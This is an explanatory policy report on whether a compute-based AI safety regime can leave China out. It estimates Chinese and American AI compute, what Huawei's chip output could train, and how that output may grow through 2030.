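# Whether an AI safety regime based on computing power must cover China while Chinese chip output stays small

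## What a safety compute regime is, and the case for and against leaving China out

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the chips that AI runs on. The most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised chips. A small group of companies design, make and rent out these chips, and nearly all of these companies are based in the United States or countries friendly to it. A government that knows where the chips are, or can decide who gets them, has some influence over who builds the most capable systems and on what terms.

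China is the difficult case because its companies build models not far behind the American ones, yet it makes few advanced chips. Some people hold that safety rules can leave China out for now, because rules for the United States and its allies already cover nearly all the compute (computing power) that matters. Others reply that a single capable developer outside the rules could undo them.

### What the chips do

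An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. Most descend from graphics processing units, which chipmakers first sold for drawing images on a screen. Researchers began training AI systems on them around 2010 to 2012, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, trace the present era of AI to that step. The chips at issue here are wired together by the thousand in data centres to work as one machine. In a summary of the same work, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence puts them at under 1% of all high-end chips made in 2022, so rules for them need not affect phones or game consoles.

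A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, chips repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model predicts its training data well. For the most capable systems, this takes months and a large fraction of a company's chips. Running the model means using the finished numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Serving all the users of a popular model takes far more compute than training it did, but a single copy runs on comparatively little hardware. Someone who obtains the weights can therefore use the model without owning a cluster like the one that trained it.

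The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the run in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on paper. At 40% of that speed, 30,000 H100s perform about 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), so a chip with half the H100's paper performance counts as 0.5 H100e.

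### Why chips are easier to govern than data or algorithms

AI developers need data, algorithms, compute, and people who know how to combine them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest of these inputs for a government to regulate.

Large training runs are hard to hide. They need thousands of chips in a building with heavy cooling and a power supply that may exceed 100 megawatts, and only around 140 data centres of that class existed in 2023. Chips are also easy to withhold, because anyone who wants to use them must own or rent them, and whoever holds them can cut the connection or the power. A published algorithm can't be withheld this way because anyone can easily copy it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. Computing power is also easy to measure, because chips can be counted and have known specifications, whereas nobody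 has a good measure of the talent in a research team.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is also concentrated in a few companies. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. It relied on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. According to the Leverhulme Centre, some steps in making AI chips have one to three manufacturers, while each of the sensitive products on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59.

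These properties hold for industrial quantities of chips and weaken as the quantity shrinks. Sastry and colleagues accept that a regulator could not find every computer running a copy of a model, particularly after a theft or after the developer has published the weights. They therefore argue for acting earlier, while the model is in training and still needs a large cluster. They also accept that some specialised models could be dangerous on little compute, and that compute rules would probably miss them.

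### Four kinds of regime

A safety compute regime uses control or knowledge of chips to make AI development safer. Most versions start from a threshold, a fixed amount of training compute above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's 2023 executive order set one at 10²⁶. Regulators would rather measure what a model can do, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) explains that developers often learn this only after training the model, while they know the size of the run in advance. (IAEA stands for the International Atomic Energy Agency and NPT for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which Belfield models two of the proposals.) A high threshold also limits the rule to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given time and the few developers who build them.

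Reporting rules are the least demanding kind of compute regime because they only collect information, and a company that files its reports may build what it likes. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) describes how the Biden order required companies to tell the federal government about planned training runs above the threshold and cloud providers to check who their customers were. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law SB 53 continues the approach by requiring frontier developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

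A testing regime requires a check before training or before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, proposes a check before release. An outside tester would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Senate negotiators were working on a similar blocking power in September 2026, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Belfield would require a check before training. A developer would submit a structured argument that the planned training run is acceptably safe, much as nuclear plant operators do for their plants, and might eventually need a regulator's approval to begin.

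A speed limit lets development continue but restricts how fast one generation of models can follow another. Anthropic has adopted a small one for itself, waiting 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help build its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends.

The strictest kind is a cap or a halt. A cap limits the size of training runs or of the clusters that perform them. Sastry and colleagues discuss one design that would build limits on connections between chips into the hardware, so that nobody could link enough chips to exceed the cap. A halt stops all frontier training for a time. The best-known call for one is the March 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which asked for a pause of at least six months on training anything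 more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, distinguishes pacing from halting and says that the 2023 idea made little sense at the time, because that year's models were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks.

A regime can also withhold chips as a penalty. In Belfield's scheme, a company that refused oversight would lose the right to accumulate the chips that a frontier training run needs. That threat works only if the company can't get chips from a supplier outside the participating countries.

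### Who is in the bloc

The covered bloc is the United States and the allied or aligned countries whose chips, data centres and developers the regime binds. No treaty defines its membership. The supply chain suggests a core of the United States (chip design, cloud companies and most frontier developers), Taiwan (chip manufacturing), the Netherlands and Japan (chipmaking equipment) and South Korea (memory). Britain, Canada, Australia and several EU states are natural additions because they already belong to an international network of government AI safety institutes. Amodei imagines a coalition that begins with like-minded democracies, shares chips freely among its members, denies them to adversaries, and admits other countries once they meet its standards.

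The Gulf states are less certain members. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want their own AI industries, and Bernabei and colleagues expected in 2024 that both might be reluctant to join an American-led regime that held those industries back. They said the same of Singapore, and of France and South Korea, which most people would assume belong in the bloc. The regime did not exist, so this forecast is weak evidence of what these governments would do. Still, France's AI Commission had already complained that the Biden order would reinforce American dominance.

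Data centres in Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries raise a different difficulty, because their tenants may be Chinese. A Chinese developer can, for example, use remote access to rent a chip that Nvidia designed and TSMC made, housed in a Malaysian data centre. A rule that applies to the chip can cover this use, because the seller can impose conditions. A rule that applies to the building depends on the Malaysian government, and one that binds only American and allied developers doesn't cover this use at all. The same chip can therefore fall inside or outside the regime depending on the rule, so any figure for the bloc's share of world compute depends on which rule is assumed.

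### Export controls are something else

Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Export controls like these withhold chips from a rival, while a safety regime restrains the developers it covers. If the United States refuses to sell chips to a Chinese company, that company may train a smaller model, or train it later, but the controls don't require it to test the model. And if Congress orders American companies to test their models, the Chinese company has no new obligations. A country can have either policy without the other, and for most of the time since 2022 the United States has had strict export controls and very little binding safety law.

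Export controls may nonetheless support a safety regime. They keep more of the world's chips within reach of participating governments. They may also preserve a lead, meaning the time it takes another country to match the leading country's best models, and a bloc can use some of that time for testing or waiting. Amodei told ChinaTalk, in an interview after the rise of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, that supporting export controls and worrying about a race "aren't really opposed". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still wants both coordination with China on safety and a firm line on chips. Belfield adds that controls could serve as an inducement if only countries that accept international safeguards on frontier AI could import the best chips.

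China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay further proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei proposes to slow China down by force while accepting that slowing AI will eventually require China's cooperation. If that reaction is sincere, export controls strengthen a regime without China but make it harder to bring China in later. Public statements don't show whether the reaction is sincere or a bargaining position.

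### The claim in five premises

The claim that a regime can leave China out usually appears as a brief remark about who has the chips, but it depends on five premises.

1. Dangerous models need very much compute.
2. Nearly all of that compute lies within the covered bloc.
3. Chinese output, the compute that a year's domestic chip production adds, stays small.
4. China has no other large source of compute.
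5. What remains outside the bloc cannot defeat the regime's purpose.

If all five hold, the regime can do its work without China for as long as they go on holding.

The first premise is usually supported by pointing to how much compute leading systems have used. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) puts the growth in their training compute at 350 million-fold over 13 years. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, and thinks another 10,000-fold increase is possible by 2030, in a data centre with tens of millions of H100e. These figures show that leading developers have used enormous amounts of compute, but not that a dangerous model must use that much, which the premise requires.

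The second premise concerns stock, all the compute in use at a given date. Anthropic claimed in a 2026 policy paper that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, due in part to export controls. The third premise concerns future capacity. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate from the same paper that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will reach 4% of Nvidia's aggregate compute capacity in 2026. The fourth concerns all the compute that production figures leave out, such as chips China imported legally before the rules tightened, smuggled chips, and chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in reply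 to Amodei that Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers these controls hold back. This doesn't refute Anthropic's claims, but it is a reason to check its figures against another source.

The second, third and fourth premises are about amounts, and they still leave some compute with an uncovered developer, meaning one that the regime does not bind. The fifth premise, that this remainder is harmless, depends on what the regime is for. If its purpose is to let the American government know what American companies are training, it can do that without covering a developer in Hangzhou. But if the purpose is to prevent anyone anywhere from training a model above a certain size, the regime fails if even one uncovered developer has enough chips to do so.

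### What the critics deny

People who reject the claim often have little in common beyond rejecting it, because they deny different premises and would change different things.

Some dispute the first claim because algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises as methods improve. A model that takes a giant cluster today may take a modest one later. A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, or by starting from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the parameters for anyone to run or alter. Belfield concedes that the approach would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many scattered sites. But if dangerous models need little compute, a compute regime will miss them in California as well as in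 China, and including China would not solve that problem.

Doubts about the second premise mostly concern members whose place in the bloc is uncertain. The bloc's share of computing power is smaller if it excludes data centres in the Gulf and Southeast Asia.

The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) counters the third point by citing Huawei's effort to rebuild the entire semiconductor supply chain inside China. Sastry and colleagues had listed a related risk in 2024, that chip controls give targeted countries a reason to develop their own supplies. On that view, the controls that keep Chinese output small now may eventually make it grow large, and the disagreement is about how long that would take.

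Some of the best-known evidence against the fourth premise comes from supporters of export controls. Anthropic says Chinese developers remain close to the frontier because they smuggle chips, use American compute through data centres abroad, and distil American models. Amodei therefore asks Washington to crack down on smuggling and remote access. In Anthropic's view, the premise is partly false today, but better enforcement could make it true. A critic can accept the same facts and conclude that controls will always have gaps, in which case only China's participation would close them.

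One can reject the fifth premise whatever one thinks of Chinese chip numbers. The Cairo Review essay argues that globally acceptable guardrails are impossible without the Chinese government and Chinese companies. Its example is DeepSeek, which released its V3 and R1 models in late 2024 and early 2025 despite the controls. According to the essay, the models lacked some of the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse that American developers prioritise. The essay adds that Anthropic apparently tested both models and judged that they posed no such risk, so the example is better evidence that developers outside a regime can build advanced models than that they have done harm. From the opposite political direction, Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that restraint at home benefits the rival who stays outside. Amodei partly accommodates this objection,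 because the last step of the September plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that they agree and others can verify their compliance.

Someone who doubts only the third or fourth premise could accept leaving China out if it had fewer chips. But a person who denies the fifth may want China included even if it held one per cent of the world's compute, as long as that was enough to train a dangerous model.

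## Three meanings of "small": share of the world, absolute amount, and enough for one frontier model

China's compute can be a small share of the world's total, a small absolute amount, or too little to build one frontier model. Anthropic's estimate that Huawei will reach 4% of Nvidia's capacity is about share, and doesn't show what a developer could train with that capacity.

### China's share of the world

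Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, uses sellers' accounts, analysts' reports and other public data to estimate who owns the world's AI chips. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total computing power of these chips at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google owned about 25%. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024.

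The covered bloc may hold less than the other 95%. Roughly 24% belongs to owners who are neither Chinese nor among those five companies. Some of them are American, but others may be in countries whose place in the bloc is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also sorts chips by owner and does not record which country the chips are in or who rents them.

The 5% leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Rented chips make up about 1 million of that. Sellers had delivered roughly 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, so China's share would be about 14%, which is still small. The 14% overlaps with other countries' shares, because a rented chip also counts towards its owner's country.

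### China compared with one American developer

Five per cent of 20 million is still about 1 million H100e. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving users. Epoch converted the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power capacity that OpenAI had disclosed into a number of chips, using the specifications of the Nvidia models OpenAI was probably renting. OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, about $16 billion that year, implies a similar number. In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave a median estimate of 1.74 million, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

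Smuggled chips greatly affect the comparison. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

| Chinese compute around the end of 2025 | H100e | Share of world total | Relative to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned, without smuggled chips | about 1 million | 5% | 0.6 times |
| Owned, with smuggled chips | 1.7 to 2 million | 9–10% | 1 to 1.2 times |
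| Owned, smuggled and rented abroad | about 2.8 million | 14% | 1.6 times |

So all of China has about as much compute as one leading American developer. Some frontier developers use less. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Meta's frontier lab used about 1 million H100e and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, used about 615,000. A single Chinese company that controlled all the chips in even the table's top row would have had enough compute to compete at that level, but many Chinese firms share the total.

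The comparison also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, and if it did so again in 2026 it would reach about 7 million H100e. China's position in the race would then look much worse, even if no Chinese developer had lost any chips. A developer with 30,000 H100e, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, would have held 0.15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025. If the world total triples, as it did during 2025, that share falls to 0.05%, but the developer can still carry out the same run.

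### What a year of Huawei chips could train

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026. Suppose that one developer received all of it and used it for a single training run of 100 days, achieving 40% of the chips' paper speed. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. The sum is then:

- 880,000 × 989 trillion ≈ 8.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second on paper
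- 40% of that ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ operations per second in practice
- 3.5 × 10²⁰ × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Most of these chips rely on imported memory, or on a slower kind of memory that limits what they can do. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the fast stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, and Chinese factories make only enough of it for about 240,000 Huawei chips in 2026. Each chip has about half the performance of an H100, so together they equal about 120,000 H100e. The same calculation gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for these chips.

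Legal and proposed thresholds are far below the larger figure. The lowest are in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a non-profit that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. The paper's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²² FLOP. The table also includes Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI lists an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

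| Level | FLOP | H100e needed for 100 days | All of Huawei's 2026 output | Output on Chinese HBM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 10²² | 3 | 300,000 times the level | 41,000 times |
| MIRI, ban | 10²⁴ | 290 | 3,000 times | 410 times |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 300 times | 41 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 30 times | 4 times |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 | 6 times | 0.8 times |

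Chinese developers have already passed the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least that much compute, and at least four were Chinese: ByteDance's Doubao-pro, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two versions of GLM-4.

Grok 4 is from 2025, and newer models have probably used more compute. Developers seldom publish the figure, but informal estimates put the largest training runs of 2026 a little above 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which would imply a higher number. However, compute doesn't increase with every model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although developing GPT-5 probably took more in total. A year of Huawei's output is thus roughly enough for one training run on the scale of the largest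 current one, and the part that uses Chinese HBM is enough for a run closer to the scale of the largest in 2025.

### Why a real run would be much smaller

No Chinese developer could get 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP from 880,000 H100e. Huawei's chips arrive over the course of the year, so they aren't all available until it ends. Half of the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate are also poorly suited to training a frontier model. They are a version of the Ascend 950, Huawei's newest AI chip, that has slower memory and was designed for processing users' prompts. Without them, about 500,000 H100e remain, enough for 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP under the same assumptions.

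Assuming 40% utilisation is generous too. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, uses 30%, which Huawei reported for a carefully tuned run on about 6,000 of its chips. Large clusters also lose time when a chip fails or a connection stalls, since one slow machine can delay thousands of others. Cunningham assumes training advances during only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time. With both corrections, the 500,000 H100e would perform between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ FLOP, or one to two times Grok 4's total.

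Huawei's software is one reason for the waste. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chips from different Chinese makers are also hard to combine, because they use different software and communication systems. A developer can give each kind separate tasks, but the main training run needs a large group of matching chips.

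To train one frontier model, those chips must also be connected. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s in August 2026. If the whole site worked as one cluster, a 100-day training run at 40% utilization would reach 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is above California's threshold and a little over half the compute used to train Grok 4. The chips are spread over several buildings in two zones, which makes it harder to use them as one cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the whole site has 7% of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

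Huawei's chips are also divided among companies, which lowers the figure for any one of them. In a leaked conversation with investors, DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips. If these are Ascend 950s, they equal roughly 8,000 H100e. At 40% utilization they could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or about 10²⁵ with Cunningham's corrections. That is less than a hundredth of the figure for Huawei's whole output. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, which it appears to keep for its most important training.

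Even these chips are not all available for training. Cunningham calculates that serving DeepSeek's current traffic would occupy much of the Huawei fleet. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D). R&D covers much more than the final training run. Developers first test designs and data on smaller models, and after the final run they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* bases that finding on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Cunningham estimates that the final run takes a fifth or less of a whole programme's compute.

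This last correction matters less than it seems, because 100 days is only 27% of a year. A developer that kept the same chips all year would have the other 265 days for experiments and reinforcement learning. It would have a serious problem only if it also had to serve many users or had the chips for just a few months.

Some assumptions could make these results too low. The H100e unit is based on 8-bit calculations, which an H100 does twice as fast, and DeepSeek trains its models in that format. Using it would double every result here on paper. A developer could also train for longer than 100 days, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The sum also ignores every chip that China had before 2026. It is an upper bound on what one year of Huawei's output could do under the stated conditions, and a determined government could get closer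 to it than the market does. If Beijing gave one developer all 120,000 H100e that Chinese HBM supports, Cunningham's corrections would leave 1.2 to 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Chinese companies have already completed smaller runs on domestic hardware. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. The training took about 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate comes from a common rule, which is to multiply the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text (about 48 billion) by the number of pieces in its training data (35 trillion), and then by six. Meituan hasn't disclosed how long the run took or how efficient it was, but Cunningham finds the account technically plausible. LongCat is competent but some way behind the leading models.

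Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, comes closer to them, and some Western commentators call it frontier-class. Cunningham estimates that its initial training took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as much data as Meituan. A programme on that scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year. Huawei should make more than twice as many in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone. On this estimate, China already makes enough chips for one model near the frontier, if one developer gets them and can make them work together.

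### Which measure matters to which regime

A reporting regime for American companies needs none of these measures, but the other kinds depend on what happens outside the bloc.

If members accept safety rules on the condition that they stay ahead of China, share is the right kind of measure. More compute lets a country's developers run more experiments, train larger models and serve more users, so the ratio between the two sides matters more than either total. Comparing the compute each country owns gives only a crude version of that ratio, because much of it isn't used by frontier developers or for frontier AI. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied frontier developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Meta, for instance, uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. It would be better to compare the research compute of Chinese and American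 frontier developers. A speed limit depends on the same ratio, since it requires the bloc to leave part of its advantage unused for a time.

A fixed cap on training compute makes the ratio between the bloc's compute and an outsider's almost irrelevant. If nobody in the bloc may train above 10²⁶ FLOP, its millions of additional chips can't be used to train a larger model, and an outsider with about 29,000 H100e can exceed the limit in 100 days. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the outsider needs only 290. A stricter cap therefore makes China's small share of the world's compute, 5%, less reassuring. MIRI's proposal follows this logic and forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries, and their treaty begins with a coalition led by the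 United States and China.

The success of testing before release depends on whether anyone outside the regime has enough compute to train one dangerous model. Figures on who owns how much compute can't settle this, because the amount needed is uncertain and falls as methods improve. Even if China joined the regime, a testing rule that used the Biden order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might not apply to Kimi K3. Cunningham estimates that K3's initial training used only a quarter of that amount.

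## Whether Chinese chip production will stay small

Chinese companies will almost certainly make more AI chips in 2028 than they do now. The third premise, that their output stays small, is therefore a forecast about how fast that output grows, both in absolute terms and relative to American output, which is also growing. The three most important companies are Huawei, which designs the chips, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), which makes their processors, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which has begun to make the fast memory they need.

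### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip starts on a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of a circuit. The factory cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. One or more processor dies then go into a package with several stacks of HBM.

Factories print circuits with light, and finer circuits need a shorter wavelength. TSMC prints its finest circuits with ASML's extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which export controls keep out of China. SMIC has to use older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the smallest features in several passes, which takes longer and adds errors. Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process would increase density by only about 20%, and Epoch doesn't expect a Chinese EUV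 machine until after 2030.

SMIC can still make a large number of these less advanced processors. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend line of AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year, but it uses most of it for phone processors and other chips, which are smaller and more profitable. Huawei is also equipping its own factories, and spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024 after buying almost none in 2022.

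Many of the dies don't work. The share that do, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. A simple formula is yield = e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI assumes, as an illustration, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone processors work, which gives a D of about 0.0026. With the same D, the yield would be about 18% for the 665 mm² die in Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, and 35% for the 400 mm² die in the newer Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so a wafer would produce more than three times as many working ones. That probably explains why Huawei accepted a smaller die, even though each one does less work.

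HBM is the hardest part for China to make. A manufacturer has to thin ordinary memory dies, stack eight or more of them, and connect the layers with thousands of vertical wires. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market. The United States announced controls on HBM exports to China in December 2024, but companies did not have to comply for about a month. According to Patel and colleagues, in that time Samsung alone delivered 7 million of the 13 million stacks in China's stockpile. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Huawei will then depend on CXMT, on a smaller Chinese maker called XMC, and on smugglers.

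Packaging is less of a problem. Chinese companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and they can still import much of the equipment. But a failed package wastes working processors and memory, and the risk of failure rises as packages grow. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations. Denser circuits can provide little of that gain, so most of it must come from larger dies or more dies per package.

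Even then, each chip would do much less than its American rival. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast on paper as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027. Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. Its new system links 8,192 of them, against 72 in an Nvidia rack, although data moving between distant chips has to pass through several shared connections. Larger systems can make the available chips more useful, but each system takes more chips to build.

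### The scarcest part sets the total

An Ascend 910C needs two working processor dies and eight working stacks of HBM. Leaving packaging failures aside, whichever part runs out first limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Patel and colleagues calculated that China could make enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but they expected CXMT to make only about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 chips. On those estimates, Huawei would need more HBM, not more processor wafers, to raise output.

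Patel and colleagues concluded that Huawei couldn't make even 1 million chips in 2026 without more foreign memory. Epoch AI now estimates the total at 1.5 million. The table shows where the memory for these chips comes from. The H100e column is based on the assumption that each Ascend 950 has half the performance of an H100, with the rest of Epoch's total assigned to the 910C.

| Huawei chip, 2026 | Memory | Number | H100e |
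|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM acquired by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Half of the chips, the 950PRs, don't use HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered chips without HBM and dismissed them because slow memory doesn't suit training leading models or running them at scale. Huawei built the 950PR anyway, for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed. So a shortage of one part limits output only until designers find a way to do without it, though in this case the resulting chip is less useful.

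The estimate of how many chips Chinese HBM could equip changed much less, from 250,000–300,000 to 240,000. The agreement between the two estimates isn't strong confirmation, since Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis.

### What Epoch AI expects through 2030

For later years, Epoch AI first estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It assumes that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. It also assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 but 65% by 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it, and that XMC will make a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and sell all of it to Huawei. Epoch allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing a chip.

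Because production is growing so fast, the five-month delay and the decision to treat the wafer figures as year-end rates together cut Epoch's estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

| Year and source of memory | Huawei, H100e | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources | 880,000 | under 4% of 23 million |
| 2026, Chinese HBM only | 120,000 | about 0.5% |
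| 2028, Chinese HBM only | about 1 million | about 1% of nearly 100 million |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM | about 11 million | about 11% |
| 2030, optimistic Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

In this forecast, Huawei's supply of usable HBM grows much faster than Nvidia's, but from a tiny base. Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. But the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte of memory rises from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing power at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. More Chinese memory therefore helps Huawei, but weak processors cancel much of the benefit.

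Huawei compares somewhat better with Nvidia on memory speed than on calculations. Measured by memory speed, its output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Memory speed matters a lot when a model is generating an answer, so H100e figures understate what these chips can do for companies that mainly run models.

Epoch AI doesn't expect smuggling on the scale in the fourth row. Smuggling in ten times Huawei's domestic supply of HBM in 2028 would cost more than $40 billion, even at a low price for the memory. The case is useful as a limit, because even then Nvidia would produce nine times as much computing power as Huawei. Estimates of how much HBM smugglers bring in are weak. Epoch infers its own estimate from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls it highly speculative.

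The 2030 figure depends on several things going well for China. Its memory makers would have to start 2 million wafers of all kinds a month and use 30% of them for HBM, which would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as in late 2026. Some estimates put total wafer starts at 1.4 million a month. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei's 2030 chip, for which Huawei has published no specifications, will be eight times as fast as the Ascend 950. A chip like that would need far more silicon, so SMIC's processor wafers might run short before the memory does. Epoch presents the result as one scenario, not a central forecast.

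If the forecast did come true, Huawei would add 12 to 18 million H100e in a single year, compared with the 20 million that existed worldwide at the start of 2026. Huawei's share of new compute would still be small because American output keeps growing. If Nvidia's production doubled between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's would be 6% to 9% of Nvidia's.

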